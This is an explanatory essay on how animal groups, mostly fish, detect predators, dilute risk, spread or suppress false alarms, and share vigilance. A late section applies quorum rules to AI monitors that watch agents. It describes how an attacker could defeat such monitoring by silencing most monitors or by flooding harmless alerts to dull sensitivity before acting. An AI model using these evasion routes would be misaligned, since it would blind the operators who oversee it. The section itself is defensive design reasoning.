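Most predators fall between the two bugs. If a predator takes *k* animals from a group of *N*, each has a risk of *k/N*, so grouping dilutes risk only when the group is larger than *k*. *Coevolutionary attack and avoidance strategies in predators and grouping prey* (Cooper and Herbert-Read, 2026) describes orcas whose tail-slaps may hit as many as 33 herded fish in one pass. A slap that hit 33 fish would hit every fish in a group of 33, but in a group of 330 each fish would have a one in ten chance of being hit.

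Some predators could hardly get enough food if their prey did not group. A blue whale feeds by taking in a huge mouthful of water and filtering out the prey, and it uses more energy than it gains unless the water holds at least about 0.1 kilograms of prey per cubic metre. Spinner dolphins herd scattered fish to the density they need, sometimes 200 times the background level, before they start to feed. Fishing boats also take advantage of grouping when they use purse seines, nets that surround a whole school.

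Anchovies scatter when a humpback whale opens its mouth, but humpbacks have responded by opening their mouths later. Leaving the group is also dangerous if other predators are waiting to catch stragglers. Cooper and Herbert-Read argue that this danger can keep prey in groups even where grouping benefits some of their predators. Industrial fishing may be strong enough to change that. Experiments have found larger schools more vulnerable to fishing, and a model predicts that heavy fishing would favour fish that prefer smaller groups.

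In *Prey aggregation is an effective olfactory predator avoidance strategy*, Johannesen, Dunn and Morrell (2014) give two conditions under which grouping protects prey that can't move. The predator must be unable to eat the whole group, and a large group must not be proportionally easier to detect than several small ones. In their laboratory trials, a fish predator took longer to find clumped larvae in cloudy water, but it ate many of them once it did.

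### Parasites that spread through the group

When the threat is a contagious parasite, each additional group member is another possible source of infection as well as another possible victim. Each infected animal can infect others, much as a compromised AI agent might pass on a malicious instruction. Predation by a heron does not spread in this way, because the death of one fish does not make the next fish more likely to die.

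Early field studies linked larger groups to more of some parasites and fewer of others. Bank swallows in larger colonies had more fleas, which spread by contact. Feral horses in larger groups had fewer biting flies per horse, and they bunched more tightly when the flies were bad. A biting fly chooses one horse at a time and does not spread by contact between horses, so it acts much more like a predator, such as a heron, than like a flea.

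Côté and Poulin combined the available studies in 1995 and found that contagious parasites increased with group size, while mobile parasites such as flies became fewer per animal. Two later analyses also found the increase in contagious parasites but differed on mobile ones. Rifkin, Nunn and Garamszegi (2012), in *Do animals living in larger groups experience greater parasitism*, did not confirm the decline, whereas Patterson and Ruckstuhl (2013), in *Parasite infection and host group size*, found it again in an analysis of 70 correlations between group size and parasites.

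Parasite risk rises only modestly with group size. Across 69 studies, Rifkin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.187 between the two, so group size explained about 3.5% of the variation in risk. The relationship was stronger in species that form very large groups, such as colonial birds. Large groups often split into loosely connected subgroups, which limits how far an infection can spread.

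Movement may help protect fish from parasites. Patterson and Ruckstuhl compared animals that stay put, such as nesting birds, with animals that range widely, including free-swimming fish. Among the wide-ranging animals, the number of parasites per host did not rise with group size, possibly because these animals leave contaminated places behind. However, the analysis was correlational and covered many different animals, and the average study included only about 23 groups.

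### Salmon with scars

Few studies have measured the risk to wild fish in the open ocean. *Group size affects predation risk and foraging success in Pacific salmon* (Polyakov, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) did so using records from 1956 to 1991, when American and Soviet researchers caught salmon in purse seines across the North Pacific and noted which had wounds from predators. The analysis included 15,977 fish from 1,309 hauls and used the size of each catch to estimate group size.

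In all four species studied, fish from larger catches were less likely to have wounds. For sockeye salmon, the odds of a wound fell by 0.6% with each additional fish in the group. With 100 additional fish, the odds fall by about 45%, since 0.994^100 is about 0.55.

The statistical model that Polyakov and colleagues used assumes that each extra fish lowers the odds by the same percentage in a group of any size. Pure dilution predicts a different curve. Under the 1/*N* rule, adding 100 fish to a group of 10 would cut each member's risk by 91%, but adding them to a group of 300 would cut it by only 25%. The model was therefore not designed to test the 1/*N* rule, but the results do show that risk fell as groups grew.

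Wound counts also miss successful attacks, because a fish that a seal has eaten never ends up in the net. If predators fail more often when they attack large groups, those groups should contain more wounded survivors, which would hide part of the benefit of grouping. If predators instead killed a larger share of the fish they attacked in large groups, there would be fewer wounds without any gain in safety, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

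In the same records, sockeye and chum salmon that were unusually small or large for their group had more wounds than fish of average size. Absolute body length did not show this pattern, so predators seemed to pick out fish that looked different from their neighbours rather than simply small or big ones. Biologists call this the oddity effect.

The usual explanation is that a predator finds it hard to follow one fish among many that look and move alike, which is called the confusion effect. An odd fish is easier to follow. Ruxton and Johnsen describe an experiment in which bass always caught a lone minnow quickly, but their success rate fell to 11% with fifteen minnows. Unlike dilution, confusion can lower the group's total losses, because the predator may catch nothing.

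Polyakov and colleagues think that predator confusion explains at least part of why salmon are safer in groups. In their sockeye and chum data, groups with a wider mix of sizes had more wounds, as expected if confusion protects the fish. Pink salmon showed the reverse and coho salmon showed no effect, but the records included only 39 wounded pinks and 14 wounded coho, too few for firm conclusions. Cooper and Herbert-Read note that predators that target the odd one out don't always catch it any faster, so oddity may attract attacks without making the odd animal easier to catch.

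If looking different is dangerous, a fish choosing a shoal has to weigh the number of fish in it against how well it matches them. In *Balancing the Dilution and Oddity Effects*, Rodgers, Ward and colleagues (2011) gave female guppies from seven sites in Trinidad a choice between a shoal of their own size and a shoal of differently sized fish. Large guppies preferred the matching shoal, and small ones had no preference. Adding fish to the mismatched shoal did not make it more attractive to either group. The researchers suggest that oddity matters more to large guppies because they make a better meal, but large guppies are also older and may have learned their preference. In earlier work, sticklebacks did switch to a mismatched shoal if it had more fish. The balance may vary between species, or the extra guppies may have been too few to matter.

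### When a warning reaches only some of the group

So far the prey have gained from dilution without detecting the predator. In most real shoals, some fish see the predator and others don't. The biologists Peter Bednekoff and Steven Lima argued in 1998 that detection and dilution can't be treated as separate benefits in such cases. How the two combine depends on how well warnings spread and how the predator chooses its target.

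Suppose that each fish, like the watchers discussed earlier, notices 30% of threats, and that it always escapes when it notices the predator and never does otherwise. A lone fish then dies in 70% of attacks. Ten such fish might fare in any of three ways.

| What happens in a group of ten | Attacks that kill a fish | Each fish's risk per attack |
|---|---|---|
| One fish's warning saves them all | 2.8% | 0.28% |
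| No warnings spread, and the predator picks its target before any fish reacts | 70% | 7% |
| No warnings spread, and the predator takes one of the fish that failed to react | Almost 100% | 10% |

In the first row, detection and dilution both work fully. The group misses few attacks, as the many-eyes formula predicts, and dilution divides the remaining risk by ten. In the second row, each fish has a tenth of the risk it would have alone, so dilution works but its companions don't help detect attacks.

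In the third row, three of the ten fish on average notice the predator and escape, leaving seven to share the danger. A fish that fails to notice has about a 14% chance of dying, rather than 10%, because the fish that escaped no longer dilute its risk. The group also loses a fish in nearly every attack, because at least one of the ten almost always fails to notice the predator.

This gives each fish a reason to keep watching even in a large shoal. A fish that doesn't look up is as safe as one that does only if warnings spread perfectly. Otherwise, it is more likely to be the one the predator takes. Real shoals probably fall between the first row and the other two, and measuring group size alone won't show where.

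### Why kingfishers attack the edge

Predators can take a group's defences into account when choosing targets, as birds hunting the sulphur mollies of Tabasco show. In 2026 Pacher, Krause and colleagues published an analysis of nearly 800 attacks by Amazon kingfishers, green kingfishers and great kiskadees, recorded in about 120 hours of video. According to Science of Intelligence, the kingfishers concentrated their attacks on the edges of the shoals, although attacks on the centre were more likely to catch a fish.

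The researchers explain this by the diving waves. Attacks on the centre set off more waves, and the birds had to wait longer before they could strike again. A bird may therefore catch more fish per hour at the edge, even though each attack is less likely to succeed. With invented numbers, a kingfisher that can strike the centre once a minute and succeeds half the time catches 30 fish an hour, while one that can strike the edge every 40 seconds and succeeds 40% of the time catches 36.

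Great kiskadees attacked the centre. They snatch fish in a quick pass over the water and set off only weak waves, so they lose less by attacking there. If the edge were simply easier for any bird to reach, the kiskadees should have preferred it too. But they also hunt differently from kingfishers, so the comparison is suggestive and not a controlled test.

Because of these choices, a molly's 1/*N* risk is only an average. Kingfishers attack the edge of the shoal more often but succeed less often per attack there, so fish at the edge may not be in more danger. Their relative risk also depends on how many fish are in each part of the shoal and which birds are hunting.

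The mollies' stronger response to a second attack near the first makes the pattern less predictable for the birds. After setting off many waves, kingfishers tended to strike further away the next time, which would spread the danger over more of the shoal. The researchers call the heightened response a form of collective memory. A simpler possibility is that each frightened fish stays jumpy for a while, so a patch of recently frightened fish reacts more strongly. Either way, if the waves make the birds wait longer between attacks, the shoal can lose fewer fish per hour, which dilution alone cannot achieve.

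## How do groups act on warnings without spreading false alarms?

A shoal gets the full benefit of its many eyes only if the fish that see a predator alert the ones that don't. But if fright spreads easily between fish, false alarms will spread too. How often they spread depends on how each fish responds when a neighbour reacts.

### The Trafalgar effect

The sea skaters of the Galápagos can't see a sardine coming up from below, but they can see some other predators, such as yellow warblers and surface-feeding mullet. For a 1981 paper, Treherne and Foster filmed eight flotillas of sea skaters while a model predator approached from one side, then measured each insect's movements frame by frame. The insects bumped into each other as they reacted, and a wave of movement crossed the flotilla at about 60 centimetres a second, much faster than the model approached. At that speed, a warning would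 cross a flotilla one metre wide in under two seconds.

The two zoologists called this the Trafalgar effect. Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson was far out of sight of Cadiz, but a chain of British ships signalled to his flagship that the French and Spanish fleet was leaving the port.

A fast wave of reactions does not prove that animals are copying one another. Animals further from a threat tend to react later, so a wave could cross a group even if every animal responded only to the predator. Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues avoided this problem in *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups allows prediction* by studying frights that occurred without a predator.

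### Startled shiners

A golden shiner bolts for no apparent reason about once every 3.3 hours on average, so in a school of 150, some fish bolts roughly every 80 seconds. Rosenthal and colleagues analysed 138 of these startles in schools of about that size. There was no predator to see, so any fish that bolted next was almost certainly responding to another fish. The escape waves travelled about twice as fast as any shiner can swim. Some spread widely, and others died out almost at once.

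The shiners did not seem to distinguish false alarms from real ones. When the researchers startled some fish with a sudden mechanical disturbance, the rest of the school responded much as it did to a spontaneous startle. A pair of giant nerve cells controls the startle reflex, so a fish has little chance to judge the threat before it reacts. Waiting to check could also be fatal for a small fish with many predators.

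A shiner was unlikely to respond unless it could see the fish that had bolted, and nearby fish were the most likely to respond. In the researchers' statistical model, each neighbour that looks larger than the startled fish lowers an observer's odds of responding by about 12%, and ten such neighbours lower the odds by about 72%. Calm neighbours that fill much of a fish's view therefore make it less likely to respond. This effect would let a fish respond to the share of its visible neighbours that have reacted without counting them.

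Groups also sometimes fail to pass on warnings of real threats. Herbert-Read, Buhl and colleagues (2015), in *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups*, tested schools of 10 to 158 Pacific blue-eyes, another small fish, in a ring-shaped tank. As a school swam round, the researchers thrust a piece of black plastic over the water ahead of it. A few fish reacted first. They turned and sped up, forming a dense band, and the fish that met this band also turned. On average, 84% of the school changed direction. But in five of the 39 trials, more than half of the fish did not turn, and neither the size nor the density of the school explained these failures.

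A school could filter out many false alarms if it reacted much more strongly to two startled fish than to one. Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, used a computer model fitted to schools of 40 shiners to estimate how close real schools come to reacting this way. In a very unresponsive school, neither one startle nor two sets off a wave of escapes. In a very responsive one, a single startle sends the whole school fleeing, so a second makes no difference. A second startle makes the most difference at the critical point between these extremes. Some researchers suspect that sulphur mollies are near this point.

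The shiners were well short of the critical point. In the model, a second startled fish enlarged the response by only 3.5% of the school, or one to two fish, compared with a possible maximum of about 20%, or eight fish. After experimenters sprayed an alarm substance on the water, the fish moved closer together and the predicted effect rose to 5.8%. These effects are predictions because the recordings contained only waves started by a single fish. Poel and colleagues suggest that a school at the critical point would be so sensitive that it would also react to noise, so the best distance from that point depends on how dangerous and how noisy the surroundings are.

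### Waiting for a second fish

Requiring two alarms before acting reduces false alarms because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If each of 150 shiners bolts at random once every 3.3 hours, the chance that another bolts within one second of the first is just over 1%. But a heron in full view may frighten several fish at once.

A quorum rule uses this difference. In *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012) define a quorum response as a steep rise in an animal's probability of doing something once the number of group mates doing it passes a threshold. They found that sticklebacks follow such a rule when they move to a food patch and when they leave it.

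Three years before the mosquitofish experiment, the team tested the idea under threat in *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals* (Ward, Sumpter and colleagues, 2008). They released three-spined sticklebacks into a Y-shaped maze, alone or in groups of two, four or eight, while a motor towed resin replicas of sticklebacks ahead of them. With no predator present, a single replica was enough to lead lone fish and pairs into one arm, but groups of four and eight showed a clear tendency to follow only when there were two replicas.

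The researchers then put a replica perch, a predator of sticklebacks, in the arm that the replica sticklebacks entered. With no replica stickleback to follow, only one in 20 lone fish swam past the perch. Lone fish followed a single replica stickleback past it, but groups of four and eight largely ignored the replica and took the other arm. Two or more replicas misled pairs about 80% of the time and groups of four or eight 30–40% of the time. A quorum of two guards against one fish's mistake, though the group can still be fooled. If each fish makes a mistake 5% of the time, two fish acting independently will both make it only 0.25% of the time.

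Ward and colleagues described the sticklebacks' choices with a formula. Suppose that *L* fish have recently gone left, *R* have recently gone right and *U* are undecided. At each moment, the chance that an undecided fish goes left is

s + (m − s) · L^k / (L^k + R^k + U^k)

Here *s* is the small chance that the fish goes left with nobody to follow, *m* is the highest possible chance, and *k* measures how steeply the chance rises with extra leaders. If *k* is 1, the fish responds roughly in proportion to the number of leaders. The best fit to the trials without a predator was about 3.2. At that value, the fraction in the formula is about 0.001 for eight undecided fish and one leader, and a second leader raises it ninefold. With *k* at 1, a second leader would less than double it. For a lone fish with one leader, the fraction is one half whatever *k* is, which fits the finding that a single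 replica easily led lone fish.

The steepness of the response affects accuracy. The researchers also simulated fish that would each choose the wrong arm a third of the time when alone. Copying others in proportion to their number gave no improvement, while a steep response reduced errors in groups of eight and sixteen. Groups of two and four gained little either way, because too few fish had chosen independently before the others started to follow.

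The replica that swam past the perch gave a false all-clear, not a false alarm. The experiment shows that a group can resist copying one careless member. The same rule would probably keep a group from copying one jumpy member, but the trials did not test that directly.

A quorum can also go wrong if enough members share a defect. Sticklebacks that carry a certain tapeworm take more risks. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* reports that healthy fish changed their response to a simulated bird attack to match their infected companions once the infected fish outnumbered them. In *Consensus Decision Making by Fish*, Sumpter, Krause and colleagues (2008) regard occasional cascades of wrong decisions as a by-product of a usually accurate rule.

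### Two alarms out of ten

The ten watchers in the running example each detect 30% of threats and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless events. If the group acts on any single alarm, it catches 97.2% of threats but also reacts to 9.6% of harmless events.

The rates for a quorum of two come from subtracting the cases in which no watcher or exactly one raises the alarm. When there is a threat, all ten miss it 2.8% of the time, as before. Exactly one reports it with probability 10 × 0.3 × 0.7^9, or 12.1%, because any of the ten could be the one that does. At least two report it in the remaining 85.1% of cases. For harmless events, the chance of no alarms is 90.4% and the chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99^9, or 9.1%. The chance of two or more is 0.4%.

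In general, the chance that at least *m* of *N* watchers raise the alarm is the binomial sum

Σ C(N, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N−j), for j from m to N

where *p* is each watcher's chance of raising the alarm and C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* watchers from *N*. The last column of the table assumes that one event in a thousand is a threat.

| Alarms required | Threats detected | False alarm rate | False alarms per true alarm |
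|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 98 |
| 2 | 85.1% | 0.43% | 5 |
| 3 | 61.7% | 0.011% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 35.0% | 0.0002% | 0.006 |
| 6 (a majority) | 4.7% | Almost 0% | Almost 0 |

Requiring two alarms instead of one before the group acts lowers detection by 12 percentage points and removes more than 95% of the false alarms. A lone alarm among ten watchers is weak evidence of a threat because the silence of the other nine almost cancels it out. Exactly one watcher raises the alarm in 12.1% of threats and 9.1% of harmless events, so a single alarm is only 1.3 times as likely with a threat as without one. Exactly two alarms are about 56 times as likely with a threat as without one.

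The best quorum depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If one event in a thousand is a threat, requiring two alarms instead of one prevents about 750 false alarms for every extra threat the group misses. Reacting to a single alarm is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 750 times as harmful as a false alarm. A quorum of two is best if a miss is between about 18 and 750 times as harmful, and below 18, three is better than two. A low quorum may suit a shoal because a needless dive does a fish so little harm. These figures assume that watchers make mistakes independently, since shared mistakes would produce pairs of false alarms far more often.

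### When a majority is the wrong number

If the ten watchers decided by majority vote, as many groups of people do, they would miss more than 95% of threats. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains why majority voting often fails in this way.

The usual argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. If the members of a group judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. It becomes almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. Marshall and colleagues point out that the theorem uses a single accuracy for each member, which assumes that members miss threats exactly as often as they raise false alarms.

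The watchers in the running example break that assumption. If one event in a thousand is a threat, each watcher is right 98.9% of the time, almost entirely because it stays quiet when nothing is there. A large group that votes by majority will almost never raise the alarm, because only about 30% of its members notice any given threat. The theorem predicts that such a group will be nearly perfect, and it is right 99.9% of the time, but it detects almost no threats. If half of all events were threats, each watcher would be right 64.5% of the time and a large majority vote only 50% of the time, so the group would do worse than any one of its members.

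A better rule comes from looking at how many members raise the alarm in each case. In a large group, about 30% do so when there is a threat and about 1% when there is not. Any threshold between those two shares will separate the cases almost perfectly if the group is large enough. The quorum *q*, as a share of the group, should therefore satisfy

false alarm rate < q < detection rate

With 100 such watchers, a quorum of ten would detect nearly every threat and almost never raise a false alarm. Majority voting works well only when 50% falls between each watcher's false-alarm rate and its detection rate.

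The rates can change, because an animal can be more or less jumpy. Suppose a fish listens for predators. Sounds are louder on average when a predator is near, but some harmless sounds are loud and some predators are quiet, so the fish needs a threshold loudness at which to flee. A lower threshold catches more predators but causes more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common predators are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Marshall and colleagues used signal detection theory, which deals with this kind of choice, to find the best threshold for an individual before asking which quorum suits a group of such individuals.

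In one example, a threat is present 70% of the time and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm. An individual with the best threshold reports about 91% of threats, but also about 64% of harmless events. A large group voting by majority would therefore raise the alarm nearly every time, whereas a quorum of 75% separates threats from harmless events. In another example, threats are just as common but a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a miss. An individual with the best threshold then reports only about 17% of threats and 2.5% of harmless events, so a quorum of 3.5% separates the two.

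Marshall and colleagues found that when false alarms are very harmful or threats are rare, a group should typically act on alarms from less than a majority of its members. Each individual is already so reluctant to raise an alarm that only a few will do so even when the threat is real. This holds if the individuals have adjusted their own thresholds. If false alarms become more harmful and the individuals don't adjust, the group should raise its quorum, as in the calculation for ten watchers.

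### False alarms on a coral reef

A quorum that works at quiet times may be too low at busy times. Fahimipour, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation*, studied how wild fish cope with this on the reefs of Mo'orea, in French Polynesia. They mounted cameras over feeding areas of about two metres by six, where fish of several species gather, and used footage recorded at least 30 minutes after people had left. They counted a fish as fleeing only if it bent its body deeply and then accelerated, and they reconstructed what each fish could see in the moments before.

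With no predator present, a fish in the shoal fled about once every 7.7 minutes. Often the first fish to flee was escaping another fish that had charged at it. The aggressor rarely threatened the others, so for them the alarm was false. Most of these alarms spread no further than the first fish, but a few set off large escapes.

In *Fish are good at disregarding fake news*, Worrell reports that the number of fish that fled had no clear relationship to how crowded the area was. Mike Gil, one of the researchers, had expected larger groups to have more mass escapes because they contain more fish that might start one. False alarms among the wild sulphur mollies also stayed level as shoals grew.

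Reef fish in a crowd see far more movement than fish with few neighbours, and the amount in the footage varied more than tenfold. Fahimipour and colleagues tested ten models in which a fish adds up the movement around it, averages it, or responds to individual neighbours. None accurately predicted which fish would flee. The model that worked best compares what a fish sees now with what it has seen recently. In simplified form, the urge to flee depends on

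current motion / (γ + recent motion)

Recent motion is a running total that gives less weight to older movement, and the constant γ stops a fish from overreacting to tiny movements after a calm spell. For example, if γ is 1 and a neighbour's dash counts as 8 units of motion, the result is 4 when recent motion was 1, but only 1 when recent motion was 7. The same dash is less alarming in a busy crowd because it is less surprising. A circuit of three linked groups of nerve cells could do this calculation, so it does not require a complex brain.

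The researchers then simulated a fish whose neighbours bolted at random more and more often. If the fish responded to each fleeing neighbour separately, or to the fraction of neighbours fleeing, it soon fled almost every time. If it adjusted its sensitivity, it kept ignoring most false alarms. Responding to the fraction worked about as well as adjusting sensitivity when crowding changed, so adjusting sensitivity helped mainly when the rate of false alarms changed.

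Adjusting their sensitivity in this way may make fish slower to respond to real danger. According to *Study finds fish assess misinformation to avoid overreaction* (2023), a Cornell University press release, the adjustment does not necessarily separate true threats from false ones. A fish that has just watched a lot of harmless commotion may therefore be less likely to react when a neighbour flees from a shark. The study could not measure how often this happens because its footage contained only escapes without predators. But Gil thinks that without the adjustment, large groups would spend so much time fleeing that they could hardly feed.

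Sulphur mollies adjust in the opposite direction, responding more strongly to a second attack nearby. Birds attack them so often that a recent disturbance may be good evidence that another attack is coming. On the reef, recent motion may mostly come from neighbours feeding or squabbling. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that past alarms should make a group calmer only where most of them were false.

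### Combining alerts from AI monitors

None of these experiments involved AI monitors, so applying the same rules to their alerts is an inference. Acting on any single alert makes sense when the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, but the disruption adds up if each command counts as an event. In the running example with ten watchers, an agent that issues 200 harmless commands during a task would trigger about 19 interruptions. A quorum of two would reduce this to slightly less than one interruption per task on average, and a quorum of three to about one in 44 tasks.

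An operator could also use more than one threshold, as mollies seem to dive first and then decide whether to continue. One alert could pause a command for a few seconds while the other monitors check it, and two or three alerts could stop the agent and call a person.

To choose a quorum, the operator would need to know how often the monitors catch real threats and how often they raise false alarms, and then set the quorum between those rates. Majority voting is a poor default if each monitor catches less than half of the threats. If the operator reduces false alarms by making each monitor less likely to raise an alarm, the old quorum may be too high, and the system could stop detecting threats without anyone noticing.

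A rule based on the share of monitors that raise an alert, like the one fish seem to follow, should count only monitors that could see the event. If two of ten monitors can see a customer's case and both raise an alert, the share is 100%. Counting the other eight as votes for safety would obscure the warning by lowering the share to 20%. An attacker can also defeat a share-based rule by silencing most of the monitors, much as infected sticklebacks can hold back healthy ones. A rule that requires only two alerts still works if two good monitors remain.

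Lowering sensitivity after a burst of alerts, as the reef fish do, could keep false alarms from overwhelming operators. But an attacker could trigger harmless alerts on purpose, then attack once the system became less sensitive. A safer version would lower sensitivity only to the kind of alert that made up the burst, and never for the actions that could do the most damage.

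## Do animals in a group watch independently?

Suppose two animals each spend 30% of their time watching for predators. If they look up independently, at least one is watching 51% of the time. If they take turns and never overlap, that rises to 60%. If they always look up together, it falls to 30%, the same as for one animal alone.

Pulliam's formula for the many-eyes effect assumes that animals watch independently. They might instead take turns, which biologists call coordination, or look up together, which they call synchronisation. Researchers can test the assumption by recording when each member looks up. They then compare the group's collective vigilance, the share of time in which at least one member is watching, with the share expected if the animals watched independently.

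### Kangaroos, waterbuck and cranes

Eastern grey kangaroos do not watch independently. Pays, Jarman and colleagues (2007), in *Coordination, independence or synchronisation of individual vigilance in the eastern grey kangaroo?*, found that group members tended to start and stop scanning together, which produced waves of watching. Each kangaroo also watched less in a larger group. Collective vigilance, the share of time when at least one kangaroo was watching, rose with group size up to seven kangaroos and then fell.

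Pays, Renaud and colleagues found in *Prey synchronize their vigilant behaviour with other group members* (2007) that Defassa waterbuck, an African antelope, also synchronise their watching. But their collective vigilance still increased with group size, even though each animal watched less. *Collective Vigilance in the Greater Kudu* (2012) reports the same pattern in another antelope. Compared with what the formula for independent watching predicts, kudu groups of every size spent more time with no animal watching, more time with all of them watching, and less time with exactly one watching. Synchronisation therefore reduces the benefit of having more animals in the group to watch, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

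Results for birds vary more. In *Coordination and Synchronisation of Anti-Predation Vigilance in Two Crane Species*, Ge, Beauchamp and Li (2011) observed crane families wintering on the coast of China and noted once a minute which birds were alert. Common crane parents took turns watching more often than expected by chance. Red-crowned crane parents synchronised their watching in the quiet core of the nature reserve but not in the busier zone around it, perhaps because moments when neither parent is watching are riskier in the busier zone. However, the study had only 11 red-crowned families in that zone, so it could have missed a weak tendency to synchronise. *Disturbance and predation risk influence vigilance synchrony of black‐necked cranes Grus nigricollis* found no significant difference from independent watching in a third species.

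Even dedicated lookouts can duplicate one another's work. Florida scrub jays post sentinels, birds that perch above the group and watch while the others feed. *Multiple Sentinels in a Cooperative Breeder Synchronize Rather Than Coordinate Gazing* compared the gazes of 25 pairs of sentinels. A lone sentinel points its bill forwards about half the time, to each side about a fifth of the time, and backwards about 9% of the time. Two birds that moved their heads independently would therefore face the same quarter of the horizon 17% to 34% of the time, depending on how their bodies lined up. The real pairs did so 43.1% of the time, which left the area behind both heads unwatched more often. The overlap may have some benefit, since two birds looking at the same object are less likely to misidentify it.

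### Rabbitfish that take turns

Almost all of this evidence comes from mammals and birds. Watching is harder to measure in shoaling fish because they can look around as they swim, whereas a grazing animal visibly stops eating when it raises its head to look around.

The clearest comparable study of fish found that partners coordinate their watching. Brandl and Bellwood (2015), in *Coordinated vigilance provides evidence for direct reciprocity in coral reef fishes*, filmed 59 pairs of rabbitfish on the Great Barrier Reef. While one fish fed with its head in a crevice, its partner often hovered above with its head up, and the two regularly swapped places. The hovering fish started 95.1% of the apparent escapes, and the feeding fish followed in 94.1% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of these apparent escapes may have been moves to a new feeding spot or to defend territory. But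 the arrangement seems to help with feeding, because paired fish took more bites in a row and reached deeper into crevices than solitary ones.

Rabbitfish pairs are stable, so each fish has only one partner to keep track of. A sulphur molly among thousands could hardly arrange turns like this. What fish in a large shoal can see also depends partly on where their neighbours are, as with the golden shiners. Davidson and colleagues calculate that small movements over a third of a second can make up for the view a shiner loses to the blind spot behind it, so a blocked or missing view may not last long. But they measured what each fish could see, not whether shoaling fish pay attention at the same moments.

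### Why animals look up together

Animals might look up together because they all heard the same noise. Beauchamp (2017), in *Difficulties in Monitoring Conspecifics Mediate the Effects of Visual Obstruction*, tested this with seven pairs of young hens feeding in neighbouring cages. When the hens could see each other, one looked up sooner after the other than chance would predict. With a wooden panel between them, the delay did not differ significantly from chance, although both could still hear the same sounds.

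This suggests copying, but the experiment used only seven pairs, and finding a clear effect in one condition but not the other is weaker evidence than showing that the two conditions differ. Another result suggests that the hens cared about seeing each other. They watched more when the panel was in place, and the hen that still had an open view of the surroundings watched as much as the one that had lost most of it.

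One reason animals copy their neighbours is that a raised head can alert them to possible danger they haven't seen themselves. But copying can also spread a false all-clear, as when sticklebacks followed a replica past a predator. Ge and colleagues point out that such errors are most harmful where predators are common.

Animals may also copy their companions to avoid being the last to flee. Etienne Sirot and Frédéric Touzalin modelled this possibility in 2009. If predators prefer stragglers, an animal that is still feeding while its companions are alert is in particular danger, which it can reduce by watching when they do. For example, suppose a hawk always takes the slower of two birds and neither bird warns the other. When both are feeding, each has a 50% chance of being the victim. When one looks up, the other's chance rises to 100% if it keeps feeding, so it has a strong reason to look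 up too.

*Negotiation may lead selfish individuals to cooperate* (Sirot, 2012) is a later model of two animals that constantly respond to each other. Taking turns watching is best if the predator attacks either animal at random, but if it picks the one that isn't watching, the pair should alternate long spells of watching together with long spells of feeding together. Radford and Fawcett (2012), in *Negotiating a stable solution for vigilance behaviour*, note that the model leaves out hunger, which would probably make the long spells of watching less worthwhile. The model also assumes that an animal always knows what its companion is doing, even with its head down.

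Copying between close neighbours can be enough to disrupt independence across a whole group. Beauchamp, Alexander and Jovani (2012), in *Consistent waves of collective vigilance in groups using public information*, simulated groups in which an animal became more likely to watch as more of its neighbours did. Waves of watching appeared in both small and large groups. They appeared even when each animal copied only its nearest neighbour, although each wave then involved a smaller part of the group. The waves were most organised when animals copied strongly and did not switch too often between watching and feeding.

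The strength of copying might also explain why kangaroos and waterbuck differ. Michelena and Deneubourg (2011), in *How Group Size Affects Vigilance Dynamics and Time Allocation Patterns*, photographed groups of two to eight rams every second for six hours. A grazing ram was more likely to look up when more of its companions were watching, and a watching ram was more likely to resume grazing when more of them were grazing. In a model built on these rules, moderate copying let collective vigilance rise with group size, as in the waterbuck. With strong copying, it either fell or, as in the kangaroos, rose to a peak and then fell. The outcome also depended on how long an animal would graze and watch on its own, so that could explain the difference between the species instead.

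Collective vigilance is an average, and the length of the gaps in watching also matters. If nobody is watching for 10% of an hour, that could mean 120 gaps of three seconds or six gaps of a minute. A predator that needs ten unseen seconds to reach the group can't do it in a three-second gap, but it can in a one-minute gap if it starts in the first 50 seconds. The rams copied watching more strongly than they copied grazing, which in the model tends to make gaps rare but long.

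### Watching less in a larger group

The group-size effect on vigilance is the decline in each animal's watching as its group grows. *A meta-analysis of the group-size effect on vigilance in mammals* (Beauchamp, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 296 estimates from 97 species and found an average correlation of −0.44 between group size and watching, so group size explained about 19% of the variation. In 43% of cases, the estimates were compatible with no effect or with an increase in watching. The average may also overstate the effect, because small studies that found weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature.

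The effect was weaker in the breeding season, when animals may be watching rivals as well as looking for predators. Too few studies had reported collective vigilance for the meta-analysis to determine whether larger groups watch more in total.

An animal can safely watch less if its companions watch when it doesn't, so how much it can cut back depends on how synchronised the group is. As calculated earlier, ten animals watching independently for about 3.5% of the time each can match a lone animal that watches 30% of the time. If they take turns perfectly, 3% each is enough, but if they always look up together, each must still watch 30% of the time.

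The effect can also come from free-riding, in which an animal relies on the others and watches less than would be best for the group. The model by Pilgrim and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. It gives each animal a fitness of

b(S) − c(v)

Here *v* is the animal's own vigilance and *c* is what it loses by watching, mainly feeding time. *S* is the group's combined vigilance, and *b* is the benefit each member gets from it. A selfish animal increases its vigilance until the extra benefit to itself no longer exceeds the extra loss. In a cooperative group, each animal also counts the benefit to the others, so it watches more.

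The table uses two of the researchers' example formulas, b = r(1 − e^(−S)) and c = e^v − 1, with the threat *r* set at 10. At the balance point in a group of *N* animals, a selfish animal's vigilance is ln(r)/(N + 1) and a cooperative animal's is ln(Nr)/(N + 1).

| Group size | Threats each selfish animal notices | Threats a selfish group notices | Threats each cooperative animal notices | Threats a cooperative group notices |
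|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68.4% | 68% | 68.4% |
| 2 | 54% | 78.5% | 63% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 87.7% | 34% | 98.5% |
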